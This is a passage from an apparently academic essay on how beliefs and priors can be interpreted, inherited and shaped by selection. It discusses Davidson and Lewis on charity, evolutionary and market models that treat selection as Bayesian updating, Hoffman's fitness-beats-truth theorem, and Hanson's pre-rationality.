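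No such translation works for a mind from the uniform tree, where each forecast is an independent random number. The interpreter could make the forecasts true only by reversing some and not others, and the list of exceptions would be about as long as the list of forecasts. Lewis's preference for simple rules counts against this. The forecasts also don't follow from earlier digits by any method like ours, so on both accounts almost every system drawn from the tree has no beliefs.

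The states of a damaged brain can get their meaning from the role the same states play in normal brains, but a mind generated once, at random, has no normal counterparts. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares a person with a mass-produced calculator. If a hardware state stores a certain number in every normal calculator of that model, it also stores that number in a defective one, even if the defect gives the state an abnormal role. Similarly, a person could have beliefs that make little sense of their own behaviour, because the same brain states are those beliefs in most other people. Lewis insists that such cases must be exceptions.

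Yudkowsky has complained about people who dismiss unwelcome cases as not minds by definition. Davidson and Lewis offer arguments and not just a definition, but the complaint still partly applies. The numbers from the uniform tree are poor forecasts whether or not we call them beliefs, and a machine that used them to make decisions would make bad ones. So it is still true that most of these draws forecast badly, although this may no longer be a claim about minds.

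The boundary between having beliefs and lacking them may also be gradual. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. If that is right, there is no sharp point at which a system becomes too inaccurate to have beliefs, and some very inaccurate systems could still have something like them.

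### Interpreting an anti-inductive mind

The backward learner is a harder case for Davidson than random noise. After drawing a thousand red balls, it has a thousand true memories and expects the next ball to be white. Most of its beliefs about the urn are true, so his argument gives no reason to deny that it has beliefs. Lewis's principle is stricter, because no inductive method that led to our beliefs would lead from this evidence to expecting a white ball. He allows for differences that come from training, such as whether someone has learned to beware of hasty generalisation, but reversing the whole method is a much larger difference.

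An interpreter determined to find the learner right might suppose that the learner swaps its colour words when it forecasts, so that "white next" means red next. The backward rule always gives white the probability that Laplace's rule gives red, so the swap makes every forecast of the next ball sensible.

Swapping "red" and "white" does not make the backward learner's forecasts about two balls agree with Laplace's rule. Before the first draw, the learner gives a probability of 1/3 to the first two balls having the same colour, and Laplace's rule gives 2/3. The swap doesn't change whether two balls match, so the difference remains. The interpreter would also have to explain away why Yudkowsky's imaginary beings admit that their forecasts have always failed, so it is much simpler to read them as anti-inductive.

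Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett distinguish five levels of strictness in the principle of charity about rationality, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. Only the strictest level rules out such an interpretation regardless of the evidence. A milder one requires overwhelming evidence for it, which a thousand failed forecasts and an open admission would seem to provide.

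However, these beings are intelligible only because they are inductive about other things. Suppose one of them applied the backward rule to words. After hearing "cow" alongside twenty cows in a row, it would give a probability of 1/22 to hearing it with the next, so a perfectly consistent teacher would be the hardest to learn from. If it treated its memory the same way, a long record of accurate memories would be a reason to distrust the next one. Davidson says each creature in his triangle carries out "habitual inductions, whether learned or inherited". A mind could perhaps inherit enough of these to have a few beliefs, but one that was anti-inductive about everything could not become part of the triangle, though one that was anti-inductive only about balls and sunrises could talk to us perfectly well.

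### What charity leaves open

Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it rules out less error than it seems to. Suppose somebody moved a man's brain into a vat last night, and a computer now feeds it the experiences of an ordinary day. Nearly everything he believes about his present surroundings is false. He learned the word "tree" from trees, so when he thinks there is a tree ahead, his thought is still about trees, and he is wrong. He keeps his true beliefs about what trees are like and where he grew up, but he forms more false beliefs every hour. A brain that had spent its whole life in the vat might be less mistaken, since on a causal account of reference its word "tree" could refer to whatever in the computer regularly produces its experiences of trees.

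The argument about first words also covers only what people learn by having it pointed out to them. A child who can't be generally wrong about cows and tables can still grow up to be wrong about the mass of a helium atom, the causes of disease or tomorrow's weather. Recognising a table involves some expectations, such as that it will hold up a cup, so a few simple forecasts may come with the concept. Beyond those, the argument doesn't show that someone's inductive method is sound or that their confidence matches how often they are right.

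Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, argues that coherence hardly constrains the choice of prior, and that good statisticians already use Davidson's other two requirements, charity and triangulation. They practise charity when they ask experts for their opinions, because they assume that informed people are largely right, and triangulation when they base a prior on data from related cases. A cautious prior that excludes only absurd values involves both, since statisticians can simulate its consequences and check whether a competent observer would find those consequences plausible.

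These are sensible ways to choose a prior, but they work because the experts have already observed the subject and the data come from it. A prior that others can understand may still be inaccurate. For example, a prior centred on one football shot in three becoming a goal is as easy to interpret as one centred on one in ten. Experts who were all anti-inductive about football would also give each other a bad prior that they could all understand.

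Sumpter's own example shows how much a shared and largely correct picture can leave out. Joe records every shot his team takes, his daughter Jen follows the running totals, and his wife Jane has only heard him say that about one shot in ten goes in. All three agree on the chance that the next shot will go in. Jen then studies Joe's old records and discovers something he had missed for years. The team scores slightly less often just after a goal, on 9.55% of shots rather than 10.05%.

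### One protected error

A mind could also be right about nearly everything and have a single false belief that it never corrects. Yudkowsky has suggested that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. One reader found this horrifying and tried to work out what it would take for the belief to survive the mind's own reflection.

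If a mind believed that 2 + 2 = 5, the error would spread unless something contained it. Knowing that 3 + 2 = 5, the mind could conclude that 2 + 2 = 3 + 2, subtract 2 from both sides and get 2 = 3. To find out how many wheels two bicycles have, it would have to count them or calculate 1 + 3, because adding 2 and 2 would give it the wrong answer. When it examined its own reasoning, it would have to overlook these workarounds or approve of them for some false reason, and it would have to avoid testing that reason against everything else it knew. It would also need a reply to every other mind that pointed out the mistake.

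A mind that believed "2 + 2 = 5" would lack probabilistic coherence, which requires certainty about arithmetic. A logical inductor couldn't keep the belief either, since the probability it assigned to it would fall towards zero. If the belief is stable, it is because the mind's design steers its self-examination away from the contradiction. The mind could then be reflectively coherent in the sense of finding nothing to change, but only because its reflection is defective.

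Good protection also weakens the case that the mind has the belief. If the mind counts, builds and pays for things exactly as if 2 + 2 were 4, Davidson's interpreter might suspect that it means something unusual by the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use raises the same doubt, because a belief should help determine what a system does.

A mind can keep false beliefs about things it hasn't tested without avoiding any calculation. AIXI with the dogmatic prior can go on expecting punishment for disobedience because everything it observes fits that expectation. An interpreter could find it right about all its surroundings, even though its one false belief would determine everything it did.

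## How selection acts on priors

Yudkowsky remarks in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* that natural selection would quickly have eliminated anti-inductive brains. The philosopher W. V. Quine had made a similar point in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, observing that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before reproducing. Neither author calculates how quickly this would happen, or which other errors selection would remove. Simple models give fairly exact answers, which depend on how closely an organism's number of descendants follows the quality of its predictions.

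### Shares of a population as probabilities

Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation. A type's fitness is the average number of descendants that each of its members leaves, and from one generation to the next

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness.

Suppose half of a population leaves three descendants each and the other half leaves one. The mean fitness is 2, so the more fertile type's share rises from 1/2 to 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4. Now suppose a mind has equal credence in two hypotheses, which gave the latest observation probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, so conditioning raises the mind's credence in the first hypothesis to 1/2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3/4.

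Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out that the replicator equation, which describes selection, and Bayesian updating are the same calculation. Each type of organism corresponds to a hypothesis, its share of the population to the credence in that hypothesis, and its fitness to the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened. Selection therefore changes the shares of the types in the same way that conditioning changes credences, even if no individual organism learns anything.

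The equation also applies to traits that aren't beliefs, such as fur. If thick-coated animals leave more descendants in cold winters, their share of the population grows by the same formula. Bettencourt and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, propose treating every type as a statistical model of its environment and defining its fitness as the probability that the model assigns to events in that environment. This makes selection a kind of inference by definition, but it doesn't show that organisms with high fitness have accurate beliefs, because the statistical model may exist only in the biologist's description.

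The match with Bayes' rule is also only partial. Harper notes that a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, whereas the probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation doesn't depend on anyone's credence in its rivals. Shalizi compares conditioning to selection without variation, since conditioning never adds a hypothesis, but mutation keeps adding types. According to Iacovacci (*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, 2026), Akyıldız (*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, 2017) showed that the equation with mutation is no longer a Bayesian update. It corresponds instead to the step in which a forecaster tracking a changing quantity allows for how it may have moved since the last observation. Iacovacci adds that the analogy assumes infinite populations and so leaves out genetic drift, the random changes in shares that occur in finite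 ones. He prefers to treat each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated case.

Harper proves that a population close to an evolutionarily stable mix of types keeps getting closer to it, by an information-theoretic measure of distance. In his analogy, the stable mix corresponds to the true distribution that a Bayesian learner approaches. But biologists define the stable mix by its resistance to invasion by other types, so a population can converge on it without anyone's beliefs converging on the truth. Selection favours accuracy only where accuracy leads to more descendants, which depends on the organism and its surroundings.

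### Wet years and dry years

*The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2018) analyses a case where it does. An annual plant lives where each year is either wet or dry, independently of the others. Each seed commits early to a form suited to wet years or to dry ones, and only seeds whose form matches the year survive to reproduce. Suppose 70% of years are wet. One lineage gives 70% of its seeds the wet-year form and 30% the dry-year form, while another divides its seeds evenly. Plants have no beliefs, but each lineage's division of seeds works like a forecast.

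In a wet year, 70% of the seeds in the 70/30 lineage survive and 50% of those in the even lineage do, so the 70/30 lineage grows by a factor of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 relative to its rival. In a dry year the factor is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Over a hundred years, of which 70 are wet, the 70/30 lineage gains a factor of

1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰ ≈ 3,700.

In logarithms, the average gain per generation is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) At that rate, a 70/30 lineage that began as one plant in a million would typically make up half the population after about 170 generations.

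| Wet-year seeds / dry-year seeds | Average share of seeds that survive | Size relative to the even lineage after 70 wet and 30 dry years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 1 |
| 70 / 30 | 58% | 3,700 times as large |
| 90 / 10 | 66% | 1,300 times smaller |
| 30 / 70 | 42% | 140 billion times smaller |
| 100 / 0 | 70% | Extinct after the first dry year |

The lineage that makes only wet-year seeds has the highest average survival, but its chance of lasting even ten years is under 3%. Growth multiplies from year to year, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of yearly growth. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that the best division of seeds between wet-year and dry-year types always matches the true probabilities of wet and dry years. The number of seeds that a surviving plant produces in either kind of year doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies every lineage's growth equally.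 A lineage's long-run growth therefore depends on how accurate its division is as a forecast, measured by the same logarithmic loss used to bound the harm a bad prior can do to a Bayesian's predictions.

Because of luck, the even lineage has a 35% chance of being ahead of the 70/30 lineage after ten years, and still has about a 2% chance after a hundred.

The same reasoning covers lineages that learn. Imagine plants that inherit a tally of past weather through their seeds and divide their own seeds according to it. Such a lineage grows over any run of years in proportion to the probability its prior gave to that exact run. If two such lineages started at equal size, ten wet years in a row would favour Laplace's rule over the backward rule by 3,628,800 to 1, just as ten red balls do. So Quine and Yudkowsky are right about this kind of case, and ten generations can be enough for selection to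 strongly favour one prior over another.

Selection can also favour minds born with a correct belief over minds with a good method of learning, as long as the climate stays the same. After 70 wet years and 30 dry ones, the lineage that always divides its seeds 70/30 is about nine times as large as the lineage using Laplace's rule, which wasted seeds while learning the frequency of wet years. After 10,000 years in the same proportions, it is about 87 times as large.

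Bergstrom and Lachmann define the fitness value of a cue as the largest loss of fitness that obtaining it could impose before selection stopped favoring it. In this model, a cue that always reveals the coming year's weather has a value of 0.61 nats per generation, the full uncertainty of a 70/30 forecast. A lineage could give up almost 46% of its seeds to obtain such a cue and still do as well as the best lineage without it. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) likewise finds that a population's fitness rises with the information its members' forms carry about the environment, provided the overall frequencies of the forms and the environments stay fixed.

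The match between growth and accuracy depends on every mistake being fatal. If mismatched seeds instead do 20% as well as matched ones, Bergstrom and Lachmann's formula gives a best division of 80% wet-year seeds and 20% dry-year seeds, even though only 70% of years are wet. If mismatched seeds do half as well, the best plan is to make only wet-year seeds whenever the probability of a wet year is above two-thirds. An organism that put this probability at 99% would then make the same seeds as one that correctly put it at 70%, and would leave just as many descendants, so selection would no longer remove the error.

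Real plants do something like this. Dan Cohen proposed in 1966 that the seeds of some annual plants stay ungerminated as a hedge against bad years. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) cites later evidence from desert annuals and from bacteria that survive antibiotics. It also warns that biologists have confirmed few cases in the wild, and that long-run growth isn't always a valid measure of fitness in a changing environment.

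### Gamblers and traders

The mathematics of the seeds comes from gambling. In 1956 John Kelly asked how someone who reinvests their winnings should bet on a series of races. *Non-genetic variability* (2020), which applies the idea to cells, explains it with two horses at even odds. If one horse wins with probability p, betting everything on it gives the highest average return, but the gambler eventually loses everything. Wealth grows fastest when the gambler stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of it each time. For p = 0.7 that is 40%, which multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4 after a win and by 0.6 after a loss. The size of the 70/30 lineage relative to the even one changes by the same factors.

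Money in a market can move between traders in the same way. In Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), traders buy tickets that pay out if a particular state of the world occurs. If they have logarithmic utility and save the same fraction of their wealth, each puts 70% of her investment into tickets on a state she thinks is 70% likely. The price of a ticket is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and each payout redistributes wealth by Bayes' rule. If the true probability is 70%, the wealth of a trader who believes 70% grows relative to that of one who believes 50% by an average of 0.082 nats a round, and the price moves towards the truth as her share grows.

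Economists had long used this idea to defend the assumption that investors are rational. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that the defence doesn't need logarithmic utility. When traders choose their own savings and are equally patient, those with inaccurate predictions eventually lose their wealth to those with accurate ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event. All else equal, such markets favour Bayesians whose priors include the truth and, among these, the ones with fewer quantities to learn, just as the 70/30 lineage beats the one using Laplace's rule.

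But accurate traders can lose if they are less patient. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of her discount factor (the weight she gives to consumption one period later) minus the inaccuracy of her beliefs in nats. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually vanishes. Suppose an accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.90, and a trader who believes 50% when the truth is 70% has one of 0.99. Their indices are

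- accurate but impatient: ln 0.90 − 0 = −0.105
- inaccurate but patient: ln 0.99 − 0.082 = −0.092

The inaccurate trader ends up with practically all the wealth, and the price settles at 50% for good.

If people can't trade on every event, less accurate traders can outlast accurate ones without being more patient. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes markets in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders may respond by consuming more now and saving less, which is the best choice for them but gradually eliminates them from the market. Borovička's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2020) found wide ranges of plausible conditions in which the less accurate traders dominate or both kinds survive. As QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*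 explains, his model separates traders' dislike of risk from their willingness to move consumption between periods, while the earlier theorems assumed preferences that tie the two together. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), the outcome depends on whether the two types of trader help or harm each other and on the difference in their trading costs.

Organisms compete on much more than their forecasts. If the even lineage of plants produced just 9% more seeds than the 70/30 lineage because of, say, a better root system, it would win despite its worse forecasts. Selection acts on the whole organism, so a bad prior can spread along with a useful trait.

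### Cheap errors and expensive ones

A false belief may also help an organism by preventing harmful errors. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, which is a snake 5% of the time. Jumping away reduces its fitness by one unit, and a snakebite reduces it by 100. Ignoring a rustle reduces fitness by 5 units on average, so the animal should jump every time, even though there is usually no snake. It should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%.

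Selection can make an animal jump at every rustle without giving it an exaggerated belief in snakes. Suppose 5% of rustles are snakes. One animal might have an accurate credence of 5% and a strong aversion to being bitten, while another is certain that every rustle is a snake. Both jump every time and leave equally many descendants, but the accurate animal's average squared error about whether there is a snake is 0.0475, and the other's is 0.95. Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle nevertheless argue, in their error management theory, that selection did produce biases like the second animal's because some errors did more harm than others in the ancestral past, and that some of these biases affect what people believe.

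Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson argued in 2010 that accurate beliefs combined with suitable preferences lead to the same cautious acts as distorted beliefs would, so cautious behaviour is not evidence that selection has distorted a belief. But if the acts are the same, selection on those acts does not favour the accurate animal either.

The difference matters when one belief guides more than one decision. Suppose the two animals also hear rustles while feeding on a carcass worth 20 units, and can avoid a possible snake only by abandoning the carcass. The accurate animal stays and loses 5 units on average, while the alarmist leaves and loses 20. To correct the alarmist's behaviour without changing its belief, evolution would have to weaken its fear of snakes at meals, adjust that fear again for snakes near its young, and so on, whereas an accurate credence works for all of these decisions.

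Christopher Stephens examined the question more generally in a 2001 paper, *When Is It Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* He models belief formation and desire formation as separate mechanisms, and concludes that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances but not in all. The alarm example suggests that exceptions are most likely where a belief affects only one kind of act and one kind of error is much more harmful than another.

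In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection had favoured in their own right. They excluded delusions, which they attribute to breakdowns, and the ordinary mistakes of a system working with limited information. They also excluded beliefs that happened to help once, cautious policies that an accurate believer could follow just as well, and harmful by-products of otherwise useful biases. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions qualified, such as people's tendency to overrate their own abilities and prospects. This result depends on which candidates they considered and on how one distinguishes believing something from acting as if it were true.

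Selection may also favour misperception in social life. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes simulated agents who act rationally given the payoffs they perceive, while selection changes their perceptions. In less competitive environments, the agents evolve to misperceive the payoffs in ways that lead them to cooperate. An agent who suddenly saw the payoffs correctly could gain by exploiting its neighbours, at least in the short term. McKay and Efferson's reply also applies here, since one could describe the same agents as seeing the payoffs accurately and caring about their neighbours. Which description is right depends on how the agents' minds work, and selection on their behaviour doesn't settle it.

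### Whether fitness beats truth

The psychologist Donald Hoffman goes much further, arguing that evolution has given us perceptions that don't resemble the world at all. He compares them to icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide the circuits underneath. In 2021 Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and three colleagues supported the idea with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*.

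Their model contains a set of states of the world, a set of possible percepts, and a fixed rule that says how likely each state is to produce each percept. A fitness function gives the payoff of every state. An animal perceives two territories and must choose one of them. The theorem compares two strategies:

- The "truth" strategy works out the single most probable state behind each percept, then picks the territory whose inferred state has the higher payoff.
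- The "fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff for each percept, counting every state that could have produced it, and picks the territory with the higher average.

If there are n possible percepts, then over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that the fitness-only strategy does strictly better is at least

(n − 3)/(n − 1).

In Prakash and colleagues' model, the probability that a fitness-only strategy of perception dominates a truthful one is at least 50% with five possible percepts, 78% with ten and 98% with a hundred. According to Worden's summary in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), animals using the fitness-only strategy drive the others to extinction, and Prakash and colleagues infer that all species perceive this way.

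An example with invented numbers shows how the fitness-only strategy wins. A green territory has a 0.6 probability of being lush, with a payoff of 10, and a 0.4 probability of being poisonous, with a payoff of 0. A red territory is always mediocre, with a payoff of 8. The truth strategy takes green to mean lush, compares 10 with 8 and chooses green, for an average payoff of 6. The fitness-only strategy compares green's average payoff of 6 with red's 8 and chooses red.

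The losing animal is the less accurate one. It acts as though green territories were certain to be lush, which gives it an average Brier score of 0.80, worse than the 0.48 for the correct probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 that the winner's calculation uses. An animal that had accurate credences and maximised its expected payoff would make every choice that the fitness-only animal makes. So the theorem shows that reducing uncertainty to a single best guess puts an animal at a disadvantage, but it gives no reason to think that selection works against accurate credences.

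Hoffman's side can fairly answer that the fitness-only animal doesn't need to store any probabilities. It can attach the number 6 to green and 8 to red without representing lushness or poison. While the payoffs stay fixed, such an animal does just as well as one with accurate credences, and its simpler brain may use less energy. *n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) notes that the strategy depends on a fixed fitness function and a fixed map from the world to percepts. Much of the criticism is about what happens when these assumptions fail.

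In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations in which they varied the number of goals that a percept had to serve. Their simulated perceptual systems couldn't change with the goal of the moment, much as a river looks the same to someone who has stopped being thirsty. With a single goal, a percept that showed only usefulness could do well. As the number of goals grew, selection favoured percepts that showed what the world was like. In the example, suppose the animal sometimes needs water instead of food, and poisonous territories are then worth 10, mediocre ones 3 and lush ones 0. Green is now worth 4 on average and red 3, so the animal should choose green. If it relied on its stored numbers for food, it would choose red, but an animal that knew the probabilities of lushness and poison could work out which colour to choose for either need.

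In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) map out a tiny world completely. It has four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and three questions that an agent may have to answer: what the left digit is, what the right digit is, and whether the two differ. There are 15 ways to group the four states into percepts. The table shows four of these groupings, with the best accuracy each allows. The last column averages over the three questions, assuming the agent can respond to the same percept differently depending on the question.

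| What the percept distinguishes | Information about the world | Accuracy on the left digit | Average accuracy on all three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Everything except 00 from 10 | 1.5 bits | 75% | 83% |
| Only the left digit | 1 bit | 100% | 67% |
| Only 11 from the rest | 0.81 bits | 75% | 75% |

For an agent that only ever needs the left digit, one bit that identifies that digit is as good as a complete picture, and better than a bit and a half that doesn't always identify it. Once all three questions matter, only the complete picture gives perfect answers. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also point out that adding a distinction to an existing percept never lowers the best attainable accuracy. A less informative percept wins because it keeps the relevant distinctions or because information takes resources. The model measures accuracy on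 tasks rather than reproduction, but it shows that a percept's usefulness depends heavily on how many questions a creature faces. The paper's introduction lists other factors, including environmental change, which Angelucci and colleagues studied in 2021 and Mattes in 2026.

Manolo Martínez raised a different objection in 2019, arguing that Hoffman's reasoning works only for creatures that respond to one cue at a time. Suppose red berries are safe in summer and poisonous in winter, blue berries are the reverse, and a bird meets all four combinations equally often. Neither colour nor season alone indicates whether a berry is safe, so an eye that registered only usefulness would give the bird no information. To choose well, the bird has to see the colour itself and combine it with what it knows about the season. In such cases, an animal that maximises usefulness first has to represent facts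 that don't depend on its interests.

*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the theorem's basic result circular because it amounts to claiming that evolution favours whatever improves fitness, without explaining how an animal could find the features that matter for fitness. Worden studies how bees and bats see and move in three dimensions, and argues that fitness in these tasks requires an internal model that matches reality. This fits what Berke and colleagues found about multiple goals, since a bat uses the distance to a branch for steering, landing and catching insects.

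The 98% figure, taken "over all possible fitness functions", also implicitly weights every function equally, as Wolpert's theorem about learners does. Most possible fitness functions look like noise, with unrelated payoffs for nearly identical states. Real payoffs usually change gradually, so a pond with slightly more water is worth about as much. Hoffman rightly stresses that gradual payoffs can still rise and then fall, since animals die from too much water as well as too little. But the 98% figure doesn't show how often the fitness-only strategy wins with payoffs like those that animals have met.

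None of these replies implies that selection makes perception as accurate as possible. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) counts both an organism's errors and the resources it uses on processing to avoid them. As brains become more efficient, they can make finer distinctions. But if the number of things worth telling apart grows faster than efficiency does, organisms remain at a threshold between high-fidelity and low-fidelity perception. Beyond that point, selection would favour blurring a distinction over using the resources needed to make it.

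### What selection had to work with

Whether a prior spreads depends only on how it compares with the other priors present. In the table of seed lineages, a population with only the 50/50 and 90/10 lineages would end up almost entirely 50/50, because an even division is closer to the truth in nats. It would stay wrong until a better division appeared. The economist Armen Alchian made this point about firms in 1950, comparing the market to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are slow.

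A better variant may never appear, and may disappear by chance if it does. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation that raises the number of descendants by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, because most such mutations vanish while they are still rare. Mutations also alter existing brains, and the way brains develop may make some rules of learning much more likely to arise than others, just as a neural network's design makes some rules more likely than others before training.

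Which prior wins depends on the conditions during the competition. Suppose the climate changes after a century, so that only 30% of years are wet. The 70/30 lineage now loses 0.26 nats a generation to the even one, and its lead of 3,700 to 1 disappears in about 32 years. Just after the change, the population would still be adapted to the old climate. Organisms that learn can adjust, but they start from priors that served their ancestors. Yudkowsky's remark that evolution fitted the human brain to the savanna concerns the same problem, since people now use that brain to reason about atoms, stock markets and distant galaxies.

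Selection had no effect on beliefs that made no difference to reproduction. Until about a century ago, a man who was badly wrong about the mass of a helium atom would have had as many children as his neighbours. Even when a belief does affect reproduction, the effect can be too weak for selection to matter much. In a population of 10,000, if a trait gives an advantage of one extra descendant per 100,000, chance has far more influence than selection on whether the trait spreads.

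The claim about anti-inductive brains is therefore narrower than it looks. Any creature that applied the backward rule to food, predators and weather would soon have lost out to its rivals. But a mind could use Laplace's rule for everything its ancestors had to deal with and the backward rule for everything else. In the ancestral environment, it would have acted exactly like a mind that used Laplace's rule for everything, and would have had just as many descendants. If minds that are inductive about everything are more common than these mixed minds, the reason must be that one general rule is easier for mutation to produce or takes fewer resources for a brain to run.

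## What the origin of a prior should change

A mind can sometimes learn where its prior came from. It might learn that its ancestors needed good forecasts of the weather but never of the stock market, or that somebody set its level of optimism by tossing a coin. Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that such a discovery can make it irrational to keep the prior. He borrows William Talbott's example of people who are convinced that fleas sing and then learn that an experimenter adjusted their brains to give them odd beliefs. Their conviction may break no law of probability, but keeping it seems unreasonable.

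Hanson, an economist, proposes a condition he calls pre-rationality, which requires a prior to equal what one would believe after learning that one had been given that prior.

### Making room for the doubt

Economists usually model a group of reasoners with a finite set of states, each of which specifies every relevant fact. Each reasoner has a prior over the states and at any time can rule out some of them. A reasoner is unsure of a fact when it is true in some of the remaining states and false in others. But the priors are the same in every state, so nobody can be unsure of anyone's prior. A reasoner in such a model therefore can't assign a probability to having been born more pessimistic.

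Hanson's solution is to replace ordinary states with "pre-states", each of which pairs an ordinary state with a list of who has which prior. With one coin toss and two people who could each have received either of two priors, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pre-states. Each person i then has a pre-prior qᵢ, a probability distribution over pre-states. Hanson imagines a "pre-agent" who holds this pre-prior before finding out who gets which prior. The pre-agent's beliefs represent what person i considers reasonable to believe about the processes that assign priors.

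For any ordinary event E and any assignment of priors p₁ to p_N, pre-rationality requires

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

People learn about genes and upbringing during their lives, when they already have priors, and the pre-agent seems to have no access to this knowledge. Hanson therefore allows both sides of the equation to be conditional on background information B, such as the laws of heredity. The condition then applies to what a person believes after learning B.

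The left side of the equation contains everyone's prior, but the right side contains only person i's. If we change i's prior so that it gives E a different probability, the left side must change by the same amount, so i must believe that she would have had a different prior about E only in situations where E was more or less likely. If we change only someone else's prior, the right side stays the same and the left side must too, so once i knows her own prior, she must regard everyone else's as uninformative about E.

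### Two siblings and a gene for optimism

Hanson illustrates the condition with an imaginary gene. Each child inherits either an optimistic form from one parent or a pessimistic form from the other. Suppose the optimistic form gives a child a 60% prior that the family's new shop will survive its first year, and the pessimistic form gives 40%. A sister and brother each have an even chance of inheriting either form, independently of each other. The table shows the probability that each sibling's pre-prior must assign to the shop's survival to satisfy the condition.

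| Sister's gene | Brother's gene | Sister's pre-prior | Brother's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Optimistic | 60% | 60% |
| Optimistic | Pessimistic | 60% | 40% |
| Pessimistic | Optimistic | 40% | 60% |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | 40% | 40% |

Given the numbers in her column, the sister must believe, by Bayes' rule, that she had a 60% chance of getting the optimistic gene if the shop will survive and a 40% chance if it will fail, and that her brother's chance was 50% in either case. He must believe the same with their roles swapped. But siblings have the same chance of inheriting the gene, and the shop's future doesn't affect that chance. Anyone who accepts this has to put the same number in all four rows, which is possible only if both forms of the gene lead to the same prior. So neither sibling can keep the part of their opinion that comes from the gene.

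The sister could find her brother's prior informative if it tended to match hers. If they had the same form of the gene 75% of the time, and she knew only that he was an optimist, her probability would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. But once she learned which form she had, she would learn nothing more from his. Hanson summed this up twelve years later, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, as the belief that "my prior had special origins".

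Differences in priors are no easier to justify if they come from culture. If children copy their priors from the adults around them, there's little reason to think that some children are better at copying the more accurate ones. Some may extract more information from what they see, but Hanson counts that as a difference in information, not in priors.

Hanson says that relying on a tendency the whole species shares may be pre-rational, but that it can't justify differences within the species. People might believe, for instance, that humans would have evolved to be more pessimistic in a harsher environment, where pessimism would have been more accurate. On that belief, the prior would have differed only where the facts differed, as the condition requires.

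Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. This matters to economists because it is hard for people who share a prior to disagree knowingly. Suppose you expect a friend's future estimate of some number to be higher than yours, and you tell her so. If you are both Bayesians with the same prior, she will take the warning into account, and you can no longer expect her estimate to be higher than yours. People often do expect this, in laboratories and in ordinary life, and under Hanson's argument they can't justify it just by saying that their priors differ.

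But sharing a prior doesn't make it accurate. Suppose every member of a species has the backward version of Laplace's rule and believes that no other prior was possible. Then there is only one assignment of priors to consider, and the species satisfies the condition as long as its pre-prior gives the same backward forecasts. As Hanson says, his argument depends only on consistency among one agent's beliefs. It extends coherence to beliefs about where a prior came from, and it can expose a bad prior only if the mind already has sound beliefs about the prior's origin.

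### A robot and a coin toss

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (Demski, 2018) describes an example that Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, raised as an objection. A programmer tosses a coin to decide what a robot will believe about coins. After heads, the robot believes every coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and after tails it believes the chance is 1/3.

To be pre-rational, the robot would have to believe that another coin is more likely to land heads if the programmer's coin did. More exactly, it would have to expect the two coins to match two times in three. But if the robot knows that the tosses are unrelated, it gives the second coin the same chance of heads however the programmer's coin landed, so it is not pre-rational.

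Yet the robot's credences obey the laws of probability. It also has no motive to change them, because like any coherent mind it expects its own credence to score better than 1/2 or any other fixed number. It can even accept the story of its creation without doubting its prior. A robot that believes coins favour heads thinks the programmer's coin was likely to land heads, and so that it was likely to get the prior it has. A robot created after the coin landed tails would reason the same way about tails.

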